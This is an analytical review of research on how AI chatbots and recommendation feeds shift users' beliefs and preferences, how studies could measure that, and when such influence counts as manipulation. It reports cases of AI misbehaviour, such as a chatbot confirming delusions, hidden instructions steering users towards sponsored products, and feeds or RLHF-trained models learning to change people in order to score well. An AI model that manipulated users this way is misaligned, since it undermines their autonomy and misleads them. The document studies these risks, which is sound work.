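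The experiments by Liu and colleagues are good evidence against the idea that a short session with a slanted feed radicalises most people. They are much weaker evidence about years of use, since participants watched for an average of 23 minutes. The first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. They would usually have missed a shift of 0.01, but 20 sessions with that effect would add up to 0.2 if nothing faded. Liu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out effects from months of exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group. They say they came close to the limit of how many people researchers can recruit for such long studies, so smaller effects may never show up in a controlled experiment. They also cite a longer study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudging the recommendation algorithm towards balanced news changed what people watched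 but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### From one week to six months

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed one part of the feed instead of the whole algorithm. They recruited 1,256 people who used X during the 2024 American election campaign and had them install a browser extension. For a week, the extension either moved hostile and antidemocratic political posts down the feed or added more of them.

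People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Both results were only just statistically significant. Three-quarters of all participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but the final survey showed no lasting effect on emotions.

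Piccardi and colleagues point out that a shift of about 2 points equals roughly three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The effect must fade or level off at some point, though one week of data can't show when, because 52 weekly shifts of 2.1 points would add up to 109 points on a 100-point scale.

A longer experiment found no sign that such effects keep growing. Researchers used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. Their five alternative ranking systems reduced hostility between the parties by an average of 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the researchers call this a small change but say it compares well with the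 effect in the one-week experiment.

If weekly effects added up, six months should have produced a far larger change than one week. The comparison is rough, because the two teams altered feeds in different ways and used different measures. The six-month experiment also tried to make people less hostile, and a more engaging feed might have a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Still, this comparison is the best available evidence on how the effects of a changed feed develop over time, and it suggests that they level off or fade rather than grow steadily. Both experiments measured feelings about political opponents, which are attitudes and may depend on beliefs about what those opponents are like.

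### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Experiments can't cover everything people do with chatbots, so some researchers look at ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations and classify them for three kinds of harm: distorted beliefs, value judgements that weren't really the user's own, and actions that went against the user's values.

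The models first rated the potential for each kind of harm. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when the chatbot confirmed a delusion, was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The models then looked for signs that the harm had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but no signs of distorted value judgements.

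In nearly 8,000 conversations, people handed value judgements over to the chatbot to a moderate or severe degree, often by asking whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was abusive. The chatbot tended to give firm verdicts, and users rarely objected.

The zero for distorted values is hard to interpret because the models detected harm through people's later actions and regrets. They could detect a distorted belief when someone acted on a conspiracy theory that the chatbot had endorsed, and a distorted action when someone regretted it. Some people, for example, sent messages that the chatbot wrote for them and then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Someone who has adopted the chatbot's values has no false claim to act on and, if they are content with those values, nothing to regret.

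The models would find no cases if Claude never changed anyone's values, or if it did so in one conversation in a hundred and everyone affected was happy with the result. Finding none therefore doesn't show whether such changes are rare or undetectable. It is evidence against a third possibility, that Claude often changes people's values in ways they regret and complain about on the spot.

The method can pick up complaints of that kind. Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The models must have found distorted value judgements in that set, because the paper reports ratings for them. Those conversations got unusually low ratings, which makes sense if the models identified them by the user's regret.

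In the same set, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm got higher ratings than average, as did those in which the models judged that someone's beliefs had actually become distorted. The high ratings in the second group suggest that these users didn't realise their beliefs had been distorted. Developers who trained a chatbot directly on such ratings might therefore reward the harm, much as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. But people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and found that it neither favoured nor discouraged harmful answers overall.

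The study can't show whether influences add up, because the researchers looked at each conversation on its own. Someone who asked Claude every week for a year whether their partner treated them well would appear as 52 unrelated conversations. Within single conversations, the potential for distorted beliefs usually grew as the user built on each confirmation, while the potential for distorted value judgements usually stayed about the same.

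Sharma and colleagues suspect that repeated influences compound, because people who act on values that aren't theirs may end up in circumstances that suit those values. For example, a user who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice can't easily go back to the life in which they valued the relationship. The accounts people followed on X could work the same way, but on a much smaller scale.

Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that individual users were changing. Different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

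### Do AI systems make choices more conventional?

Small influences could also add up across people if AI systems nudge everyone towards the same popular options. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, computational social scientist Sandra Matz argues that language models predict what is most likely to come next, which "by definition" is average. She expects them to make people's decisions more alike, such as which film to watch or what colour to paint a wall.

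Matz's own experiments gave mixed results. In *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025), Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues first used old Facebook data from 1,000 people, repeatedly asking a chatbot to choose between two pages that a person already followed. The chatbot's picks were more popular than random picks from the same pairs (*d* = 0.21). When it had a description of the person, this effect was much smaller (*d* = 0.08), but its picks covered a narrower range of topics (*d* = 0.31).

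The second experiment compared AI choices with new choices by 348 people, who picked 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, books or podcasts. A chatbot that knew nothing about them chose items that were far more popular than theirs (*d* = 2.20), but also more varied. A chatbot given a summary of their past ChatGPT conversations chose items that were less popular than theirs (*d* = 0.74). Its choices were slightly less varied on one measure and about equally varied on another. Matz's explanation therefore fits the generic chatbot well but not the personalised one.

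Both experiments measured what a chatbot chose for people, which doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. The second also tested whether AI affects what people choose for themselves. Some participants saw the items in random order and others in an order chosen by ChatGPT. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied their choices were. People who can see all the options and make the final choice may therefore be fairly well protected, at least over a single session.

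The risk may be greater for people who let an AI agent choose for them. When Matz and colleagues had the chatbot pick items one at a time, or gave it the person's earlier choices of the same kind, its picks tended to become more popular and less varied. A real agent would probably do both, picking tonight's film based on what its user has already watched. If the user has mostly watched the agent's own picks, each choice could narrow the next. After a year, the user might have come to prefer the narrower range, since people often grow to like what is familiar, or might have become bored and gone back to choosing for themselves.

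## How could a study show that an AI system changed a preference?

Suppose someone lets an AI agent pick their films for a year, then starts choosing for themselves again and watches only thrillers. Their choices alone don't show whether their tastes, their beliefs or only their attention changed. To show that a preference changed, researchers have to measure people's beliefs and attention, or hold them fixed, and find that the choices still differ.

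### Why choices are not enough

Economists call this an identification problem, because the data fit several explanations and collecting more of the same data doesn't help. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that many people prefer fairness.

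Manski shows that selfish people could behave the same way. The table applies his example to $100. The selfish proposers care only about their own payout, while the fair-minded ones care equally about both players' payouts.

| What the proposer believes | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of acceptance rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $50 | $25 | $50 |
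| It rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% for $50 | $50 | $50 |
| It rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% for $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six proposers in the table offer half. Suppose the selfish proposer in the first row talks to a chatbot and then offers $50 instead of $25. They may have started to care about the other player, or they may still be selfish but now expect people to refuse low offers. Manski's solution is to ask people to state their expectations as probabilities, instead of assuming what they expect.

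*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that in one class of model, no amount of passively observed feedback, such as a platform's records of clicks, can reveal a user's hidden bias. Researchers have to intervene, and they need randomised controls to tell a changed belief from tiredness, annoyance or distrust.

### A measurement beforehand and a baseline

The closest existing test of preference change shows why researchers need to know people's initial preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI in future, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger.

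Most of the gap between the groups seems to have come from people who talked to a stranger and then wanted AI less. The group sizes imply that about 68 per cent of the chatbot group had chosen AI before the conversation, and that share hardly changed. The other group started at about 62 per cent and fell by 17 points. This is uncertain, because the two questions differed slightly and no group went without a conversation.

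The size of a preference change depends on what the system is compared with. Kanwal and Tran define it as the distance between the preferences people would be expected to have with the system and those they would have with a specified alternative. The alternative could be no chatbot, a different chatbot or another way of spending the time.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people assigned to use a chatbot with people assigned to play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had kept using it, while 40 of 65 in the other group had kept playing word games. This comparison makes it harder to interpret the continued chatbot use as a new habit.

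### Beliefs and attention

Shi and colleagues also measured beliefs before and after the conversation. People who talked to the chatbot came to see AI as much more supportive (*d* = 0.91) and less judgmental (*d* = 0.50). Those who had wanted a human ended up rating AI's support about as highly as those who had chosen AI rated it at the start. People who became keener on AI may simply have learned that it was better at something they already wanted.

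To separate changes in preferences from changes in beliefs, researchers can study people for whom the information isn't new. This is safer than comparing people who ended up with the same beliefs, because belief ratings are imprecise and the people whose beliefs changed may differ from the others in other ways. Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, used this approach with a new brand of yogurt. Advertisements that inform should mainly affect people who have never tried the brand, while those that create an attractive image should affect everyone. The yogurt advertisements mainly affected people who hadn't tried it, which suggests that they worked by informing. Similarly, if a chatbot made people keener on a city, and the effect was just as strong among people who had lived there for years, new information would be an unlikely explanation.

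A study needs to test attention separately. *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* describes a test that uses only data on choices. If shoppers consider every product, making product A slightly more expensive should affect demand for B as much as the same change to B's price affects demand for A. If the two effects differ, some shoppers probably aren't considering all the products. A simpler method is to show people every option and its main features and see whether they still choose differently.

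### Trade-offs with the facts fixed

Conjoint experiments measure how each attribute of an option affects people's choices. In *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2019), Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues showed 503 Americans 15 pairs of imaginary presidential candidates and asked which of each pair they preferred. A table listed ten attributes of each candidate, such as age, military service and climate policy. Software varied these attributes at random, so researchers can estimate an attribute's average effect by comparing how often people choose candidates with and without it. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2013), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto proved that this method works without assumptions about how people combine the attributes when they choose.

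The same method can measure how much people value one thing in terms of another. Suppose people choose between jobs, and being near family raises the chance that they pick a job by 20 percentage points, while each extra $1,000 of salary raises it by 2. Being near family is then worth about $10,000 a year to them. If the effect of being near family falls to 12 points after they have used a chatbot for some months, and the effect of salary stays the same, being near family is worth about $6,000. Since the tables state each job's salary and its distance from family, a new belief about either can't explain the change.

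Beliefs about things the tables leave out could still explain a change in people's choices. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling a country a democracy changes people's beliefs about where it is. Someone who reads that a job is far from home might similarly assume that it is in an expensive city. Researchers can state the cost of living too, but they can't list everything. People may also take shortcuts if a table is too long, although Bansak and colleagues report that people in online surveys cope well with many attributes. A study should therefore ask separately about the beliefs most likely to matter, including what people think living near family would bring them.

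### New situations and later dates

Since people may just remember an earlier answer, a study should also test choices they never discussed with the chatbot. Someone who now cares less about living near family when choosing a job should also care less about it when deciding where to retire. Rahman and colleagues did this by using a new dilemma each time.

Researchers also need to follow up after people have stopped using the system and find out which other AI tools they have used since. In a healthcare trial, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients given access to a chatbot still had more diagnostic tests three to six months later, although their access had ended with the original visit. The chatbot may have permanently changed what these patients wanted from doctors, or they may have continued to consult other AI tools that kept suggesting tests.

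### Awareness and disclosure

To find out whether people noticed an influence, researchers should ask them separately whether their preferences have changed, in which direction and why. Researchers should start with open questions, because asking people whether the chatbot influenced them suggests that it might have.

Finally, researchers should tell participants what the system did, show them their earlier answers and let them choose again. If people go back to their old choices, they may have chosen differently because they trusted the system. If they don't, their approval of the change may also come from the system's influence, like Alice's approval of her assistant. Researchers can compare this approval with the changes people said at the start they would welcome.

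### How many people a study needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule for comparing the averages of two groups. With the effect size *d*, it is

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*².

A study of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size *d* and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the 16 from these two percentages, which correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors. Adding 0.84 and 1.96, squaring the sum and doubling the result gives 15.7, which rounds to 16.

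A study needs 100 people per group to detect a shift of *d* = 0.4, roughly what Rahman and colleagues found after one conversation. A shift of 0.05 is an eighth as large, so detecting it takes 64 times as many people, or 6,400 per group.

This makes slow drift hard to detect early on. Suppose a chatbot shifts a preference by 0.05 every month. A study would need 6,400 people per group to detect the shift after one month. If every shift lasted, the total after six months would be 0.3, and about 180 people per group would be enough. But if half of the accumulated change faded each month, the total would level off at about 0.1, and the study would still need about 1,650 people per group. So if a small six-month study found no change, that would be evidence against steady accumulation, but the study could easily have missed a shift of 0.1.

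### A six-month study of a chatbot

Suppose researchers want to know whether getting advice from a chatbot makes people care more about their careers and less about living near their families. They randomly assign people to three groups. One discusses everyday decisions with the chatbot for ten minutes each weekday. Another spends the same time reading advice that people wrote about similar decisions. The third has no task. Everyone reports which other AI tools they use.

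At the start, after three months and after six months, all participants do the following:

1. They choose between two jobs described in ordinary advertisements, which give the location but don't mention family.
2. They estimate the chances that moving away for work would lead to promotion, and that it would make them lose touch with their family.
3. They choose between 15 pairs of jobs in tables that state the salary, hours, cost of living, distance from family and chance of promotion.

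After six months, participants also choose between a real travel voucher for visiting family and a training course of the same price. The tasks then stop. Three months later, participants repeat the three steps and answer questions about whether they have changed. The researchers reveal the study's purpose, show participants their first answers and let them go through the job tables again.

As a rough guide to dropout, 89 per cent of participants finished Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. At that monthly rate, about half would remain after six months. Detecting a shift of 0.1 requires 1,600 people per group at the end of the study. Adjusting for people's first answers could halve that number if those answers correlate at about 0.7 with the later ones. A six-month study would then need to start with about 1,650 people per group, or nearly 5,000 across three groups.

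| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The chatbot group's estimates of the chances change, but its choices in the tables don't | Changed beliefs, which accurate information might correct |
| Only its choices between the advertisements change | Probably changed attention, since the tables remind people of family |
| Its choices in the tables change, but not three months after the tasks stop | A temporary change of preference, or one that continued use has to renew |
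| Its choices in the tables and its choice of voucher change, and the tables still show the change three months later | Good evidence of a lasting change of preference |
| The chatbot and reading groups change equally, but the third group doesn't | An effect of thinking about such decisions, which the chatbot did not add to |
| No group changes | An average shift much larger than 0.1 is unlikely |

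Beliefs and trade-offs would probably both change somewhat. The tables would then show how much of the difference remains once everyone has the same facts. The average change could also be zero because people moved in opposite directions, so the researchers should check whether individual answers changed more in the chatbot group than in the others. If the people who disliked the chatbot dropped out, those who stayed might seem to have changed when they had differed from the other groups from the start.

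### What could still go wrong

Asking people questions can change what they do. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.24. A later review, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, puts the effect of questionnaires at only 0.06, but that is about as large as a month's drift in the example above. All three groups answer the same questions, so this effect should mostly cancel out. It might not if questions about family led people to bring up family with the chatbot. The researchers could check by leaving out the first questionnaire for some people in each group.

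People may also say what they think researchers want to hear. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling some of them the purpose didn't alter the results. This makes the problem less of a worry in short online surveys, but people who have talked to a chatbot for months might feel more loyal to it. The voucher helps here because people have to give something up to choose it.

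Asking people whether their preferences have changed is less reliable than measuring those preferences twice. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed 530 people who had described how they wanted AI to behave about 22 months earlier, and 92 per cent agreed that their old answer still represented their preferences. But they were looking at that answer when they agreed, and the experiments on choice blindness suggest that many people will accept an answer presented as their own even when it isn't.

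The hardest problem to avoid is that almost everyone has already used AI. In the same research, the share of participants who had never used a language model fell from 19.4 per cent in 2023 to 2.1 per cent in 2025. A new study can therefore test the effect of more AI use, or of a different system, but it can't show what people would have wanted if they had never used AI. Companies could help by releasing new features to a random group of users first and measuring preferences among users with and without them.

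### Can AI models estimate the shift?

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible shortcut for developers who don't want to wait nine months for an answer, but it measured beliefs rather than preferences. In the PUPPET study, 1,035 American and British adults asked GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Some versions of the chatbot had hidden instructions that were either harmful, such as steering people towards sponsored products, or beneficial, such as pointing out cheaper ones. Harmful instructions shifted beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction, while beneficial ones had no significant effect. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user also made no significant difference.

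The researchers then gave four AI models each conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. When the models had no personal information about the participants, the correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The most accurate model, GPT-4o, was off by 14 points on average. According to the paper's summary, models underestimate how far beliefs move, but the detailed results are mixed. The average shift was 3.3 points, while GPT-4o predicted 2.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.5 and Llama 3.1 6.1. Newer models may do better, but these four could not reliably tell which people had changed their minds.

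There seems to be no equivalent benchmark for preferences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people who talked to an AI system with a group that didn't, but its measure of "belief change" also includes changes in preference. To build a benchmark that separates the two, researchers would need to collect conversations and measure each person's beliefs and trade-offs before and after. PUPPET covers only a single session, whereas a benchmark for slow drift would need months of conversations from each person.

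## Which influences on preferences are acceptable, and can AI be designed to keep to them?

Changing someone's preferences can be acceptable, so even a perfect measurement of how far an AI system had shifted them wouldn't show that it had wronged the person. Teachers try to make children enjoy reading, therapists help people to want alcohol less, and friends pass on their tastes without trying. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately cultivate fairness and tolerance, and health services try to change what smokers want. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation.

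Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for telling acceptable influences on preferences from unacceptable ones. Most assume a manipulator who knows what they are doing, so they are hard to apply to a feed that learned to shift users' tastes because doing so increased clicks.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to your judgment, and coercion leaves you only one acceptable option. In both cases, you know what is happening and make the decision yourself. A manipulator exploits your weaknesses to steer the decision without your knowing. Susser and colleagues accept that everyone is influenced, but they think people are still part authors of their lives as long as they can treat their own reasons as the ones that count.

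An advantage of this test is that nobody has to judge the new preference, only how it came about. But it misses nagging and guilt trips, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), people commonly count as manipulation although the target can hardly fail to notice them. One reply is that only the manipulator's intentions need to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) combines the two ideas, defining AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

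It is unclear what a user must be unaware of for a feed's influence to count as covert. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists several possibilities, including how the system makes decisions, how developers trained it, and that it is operating at all. Most users know that software picks their posts, but few could say why it picked a particular one, and the developers may not know either. Almost every feed therefore influences people covertly if not knowing the reason is enough, but hardly any does if users only need to know that the software exists.

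### Bypassed reasoning and induced mistakes

Another proposal defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this definition is too narrow if "bypasses" means that the person doesn't deliberate at all, which is how people imagine subliminal advertising to work. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has still thought about what to do, and so has someone who chooses between recommended videos.

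The philosopher Robert Noggle suggests that manipulators induce mistakes. As Susser and colleagues summarise his theory, beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things people have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means pushing one of these away from its ideal. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and accepts that it explains many standard cases, but rejects it. The theory applies directly to preference change because it sets a standard for desires as well as beliefs.

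Susser and colleagues answer Noggle with two stories about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends tempt this person by parading fine martinis in front of them. Susser and colleagues say this isn't manipulation, because the person can see the temptation and struggle against it. In the second, friends secretly plan to discourage the person from drinking by posting articles about the calories in alcohol. Susser and colleagues say this is manipulation, even though it leads to a better decision.

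Not everyone will agree about the first story, especially if the person is a recovering alcoholic. The disagreement matters for AI because much of what a video app does is open temptation. An app that makes people want what they have no reason to want could be unacceptable under Noggle's theory but would pass the hidden-influence test.

But Noggle's theory also has trouble with a feed that nobody designed to manipulate. He measures mistakes against the manipulator's view of the ideals, and recommendation software presumably has no view about what its users should want. Another philosopher, Anne Barnhill, instead uses ideals that serve the target's interests. Her version could cover a feed, but someone would have to decide whether a jogger has good reason to want to run marathons, and even full information may not settle that.

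### Harm without intent

A feed can harm people even if no one meant it to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss one definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of people who stay on a platform when they don't want to. Each session may only keep them from doing the laundry, but the sessions can add up to years of scrolling.

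Harm is a good reason to change a feed, but it isn't a test for manipulation. The friends who posted about calories may have done the drinker good. Whether a changed preference is harmful can also depend on who is judging. The jogger may now think marathons have improved their life, while their earlier self would have regretted the lost weekends.

Many accounts of manipulation also require intent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't imply that it has a mind. Researchers can look for such planning by changing the effects of the system's actions and seeing whether it adapts. The feed in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation would probably meet this standard, because it showed left-wing users right-wing posts that served its objective only by changing those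 users. A feed that chose the same posts at random would not meet it.

Outsiders can't easily run such a test on a commercial feed, but they may not need to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how. *Manipulation and the AI Act* similarly suggests that intent could be attributed to an AI system based on its foreseeable effects, much as the law treats negligence. A company seems reckless if it rewards its software for clicks, knows that this could change people's tastes, and never checks. That description is less fair if the company checked carefully and missed the effect.

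### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin would compare a change in someone's preferences with that person's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about what they want and how their wants change. This test doesn't depend on intent, so it can be applied to any feed. It also covers how the change happens. For example, someone may want to enjoy exercise but not want an app to make them enjoy it by making them ashamed of their body.

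By this standard, leaving a preference alone can also be wrong. If someone wants to lose their taste for celebrity gossip, a feed that keeps showing it to them may trap them in a preference they don't want.

Ashton and Franklin suggest a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone who had watched a few 1970s musicals could say they weren't a lasting interest. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend there next month and take the answer into account. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

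Consent of this kind would be hard to obtain. Film classifications describe what is in a film, but a recommender would have to predict how a video will affect a particular person. The AI models in the PUPPET study were poor at predicting how one conversation would change someone's beliefs, and the effect of a year of videos is presumably harder to predict. Platforms that earn money from attention also have little reason to ask people whether they want to spend less time on the platform.

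Some meta-preferences also don't deserve to be followed. For example, a person might want to become more hostile to a minority. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A system could also change the meta-preferences themselves.

This is still the most practical of the tests for a feed that nobody designed to manipulate, as long as someone asks users before the feed has had much time to change them. It helps less with questions people have never thought about. Few users, for instance, will have decided whether they want to care more about crime.

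### Eight objectives for an AI system

Developers who want a system to respect such limits have to turn them into an objective it can maximise. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives in their 2024 paper on changing preferences. Most differ in which version of the person scores the system's actions.

They tested the objectives on several imaginary people, including Bob, whom a feed can turn into a conspiracy theorist, Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can urge Diana to exercise. She doesn't want it to when she is tired, but exercise energises her, and then she wants it to urge her even when she is tired.

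The table shows what the system should do under each objective when Bob still dislikes conspiracy theories, Derek isn't yet a poet and Diana is tired. The answers apply when the system runs for at least three steps.

| What the system does | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the person's preferences at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone | Urge her to exercise |
| Serves their final preferences | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step | Urge her to exercise |
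| Serves their initial preferences | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Serves the preferences they would have had anyway | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Serves their preferences at each moment, but may not influence them | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
| Plans only one step ahead | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
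| Serves one privileged set of preferences | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Acts only if every possible version of the person prefers the result to inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

**Present, final and initial preferences.** An AI that serves Bob's preferences at each moment converts him, because the converted Bob's high scores soon outweigh the original Bob's one bad score. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is a net gain for Bob only if the two Bobs' scores are comparable. If the original Bob knew how the scores would be used, he could report a much lower one to prevent the conversion. The converted Bob could then report a higher one, and so on without end.

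A system that serves final preferences also converts Bob, since only the converted Bob's preferences count. It keeps Derek writing poetry until the last step and then stops doing so, presumably so that he returns to his old ambition in time to approve of having been a poet. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF resembles this objective because people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, so the chatbot can score well by winning them over.

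Serving initial preferences protects Bob only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, since otherwise it locks him in.

An assistant could aim to satisfy **the preferences its user would have had without it**. This could avoid locking Bob into conspiracy theories if he would have lost interest in them on his own. But the assistant wouldn't try to help people become better than they would have been alone. This objective also fails Derek, whose ambition would have lasted without the assistant, so the assistant pushes him into a life he hates.

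Under a **no influence** rule, the system may act only in ways that leave a person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without it. This protects Bob and Derek, but it would also stop a mathematics app from making a child enjoy mathematics. In most of the examples, the rule leaves the system unable to do anything.

A system that considers only its next score doesn't show the original Bob conspiracy videos, because the first one would lose it 100 points. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing them to him. It also chooses clickbait and can't plan ahead to help people.

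Developers could choose a **privileged set** of preferences for the AI to serve, here those of the original Bob and the energised Diana. This gives the result they think is right, but only because they have made the moral judgment themselves.

Carroll and colleagues call their most cautious proposal "ParetoUD". The system may act only if every version of the person it could bring about thinks the result is at least as good as if it had done nothing. Among the permitted strategies, it must choose one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. The original Bob would veto conversion, and tired Diana would veto being urged to exercise. The trainer could use a gentler reminder if both Dianas preferred it to silence.

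Kanwal and Tran object that this would often lead the system to do nothing, because inaction always passes the test. They are probably right about people who would disagree strongly with their later selves. But the system isn't allowed to do nothing when it has an option that some version of the person prefers to inaction and no version considers worse.

Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples suggests that ParetoUD can also be too permissive. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD recommends this. The man originally scored his situation at minus 1 and would have scored drinking two units at 0, but his anxious self scores it at minus 5. Every version of him prefers two units to one, so none vetoes the plan,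 even though he ends up feeling worse. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

### Why no formula settles it

Carroll and colleagues gave the two cases the same mathematical structure, so in the table the system converts Bob when, and only when, it urges Diana to exercise. Someone who thinks the trainer should encourage Diana but the feed shouldn't convert Bob can't get both results from a rule based only on the scores. They could privilege a different version of the person in each case, but then they would be deciding case by case.

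Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers can either restrict a system to changes that are clearly good, and risk having it do very little, or decide which influences are acceptable, and risk being wrong. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it. This is only partly reassuring, because a friend who treats Bob and Diana differently is using knowledge about exercise and conspiracy theories that the scores don't include.

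The examples are also deliberately simple. They prove that each objective can go wrong, but they don't show how often it would. Serving people's initial preferences, for example, might work well enough for a shop that sells printer ink.

### A limit on how far a system may move people

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the amount of influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance, at step *t*, between the preferences a person would be expected to have with the system and under a baseline. A system must then satisfy

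Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every step,

where *B* is a total budget for influence and *δ* is a limit for each step. Within these limits, the system may try to serve the person as well as it can.

Suppose the jogger's wish to run marathons moves half a point further from the baseline each week, on a 100-point scale. The weekly distances are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, reaching 26 after a year, and they add up to 689. Suppose another feed moves the wish 13 points in the first week and no further. The distance is then 13 every week and the total is 676, so a budget of 700 would allow either feed.

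Kanwal and Tran want the second limit to restrict how fast people change, but as written it restricts how far someone is from the baseline at any moment. With a limit of 20, the slow feed, which adds half a point of distance a week, would break the rule in week 41, while the feed that moved the jogger 13 points in one week would never break it. To restrict speed, the rule would have to limit how much the distance grows from one week to the next.

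The total budget has a similar quirk. It counts a lasting change again at every step, so a shift of one point would use up 52 points a year. Over a long enough period, any lasting change would exceed the budget, including one the person had asked for.

If developers calculated the distance from average preferences across all users, a feed that pushed left-wing people further left and right-wing people further right could appear to have no influence. They would need to calculate it separately for each person or type of person, using estimates of preferences that they can't observe directly.

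Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch and don't specify the numbers. They add other limits, which they also call "meta-preferences", although these are rules for the system rather than wishes each user has expressed. Under one, the system shouldn't worsen factual errors that affect what people want. Under another, people must approve at the end of how things went. That rule alone would have the same weakness as serving final preferences, but a cap on influence would limit how far the system could go to win their approval.

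### Choosing the baseline

The effect of any such limit depends on the baseline used to measure the change. Suppose a child's interest in mathematics would stay the same without lessons, rise by 15 points with a human tutor and rise by 20 with an AI tutor. The AI tutor has moved the child 20 points compared with no lessons, but only 5 compared with a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention may be a suitable baseline in some settings, and a human tutor may be suitable in education.

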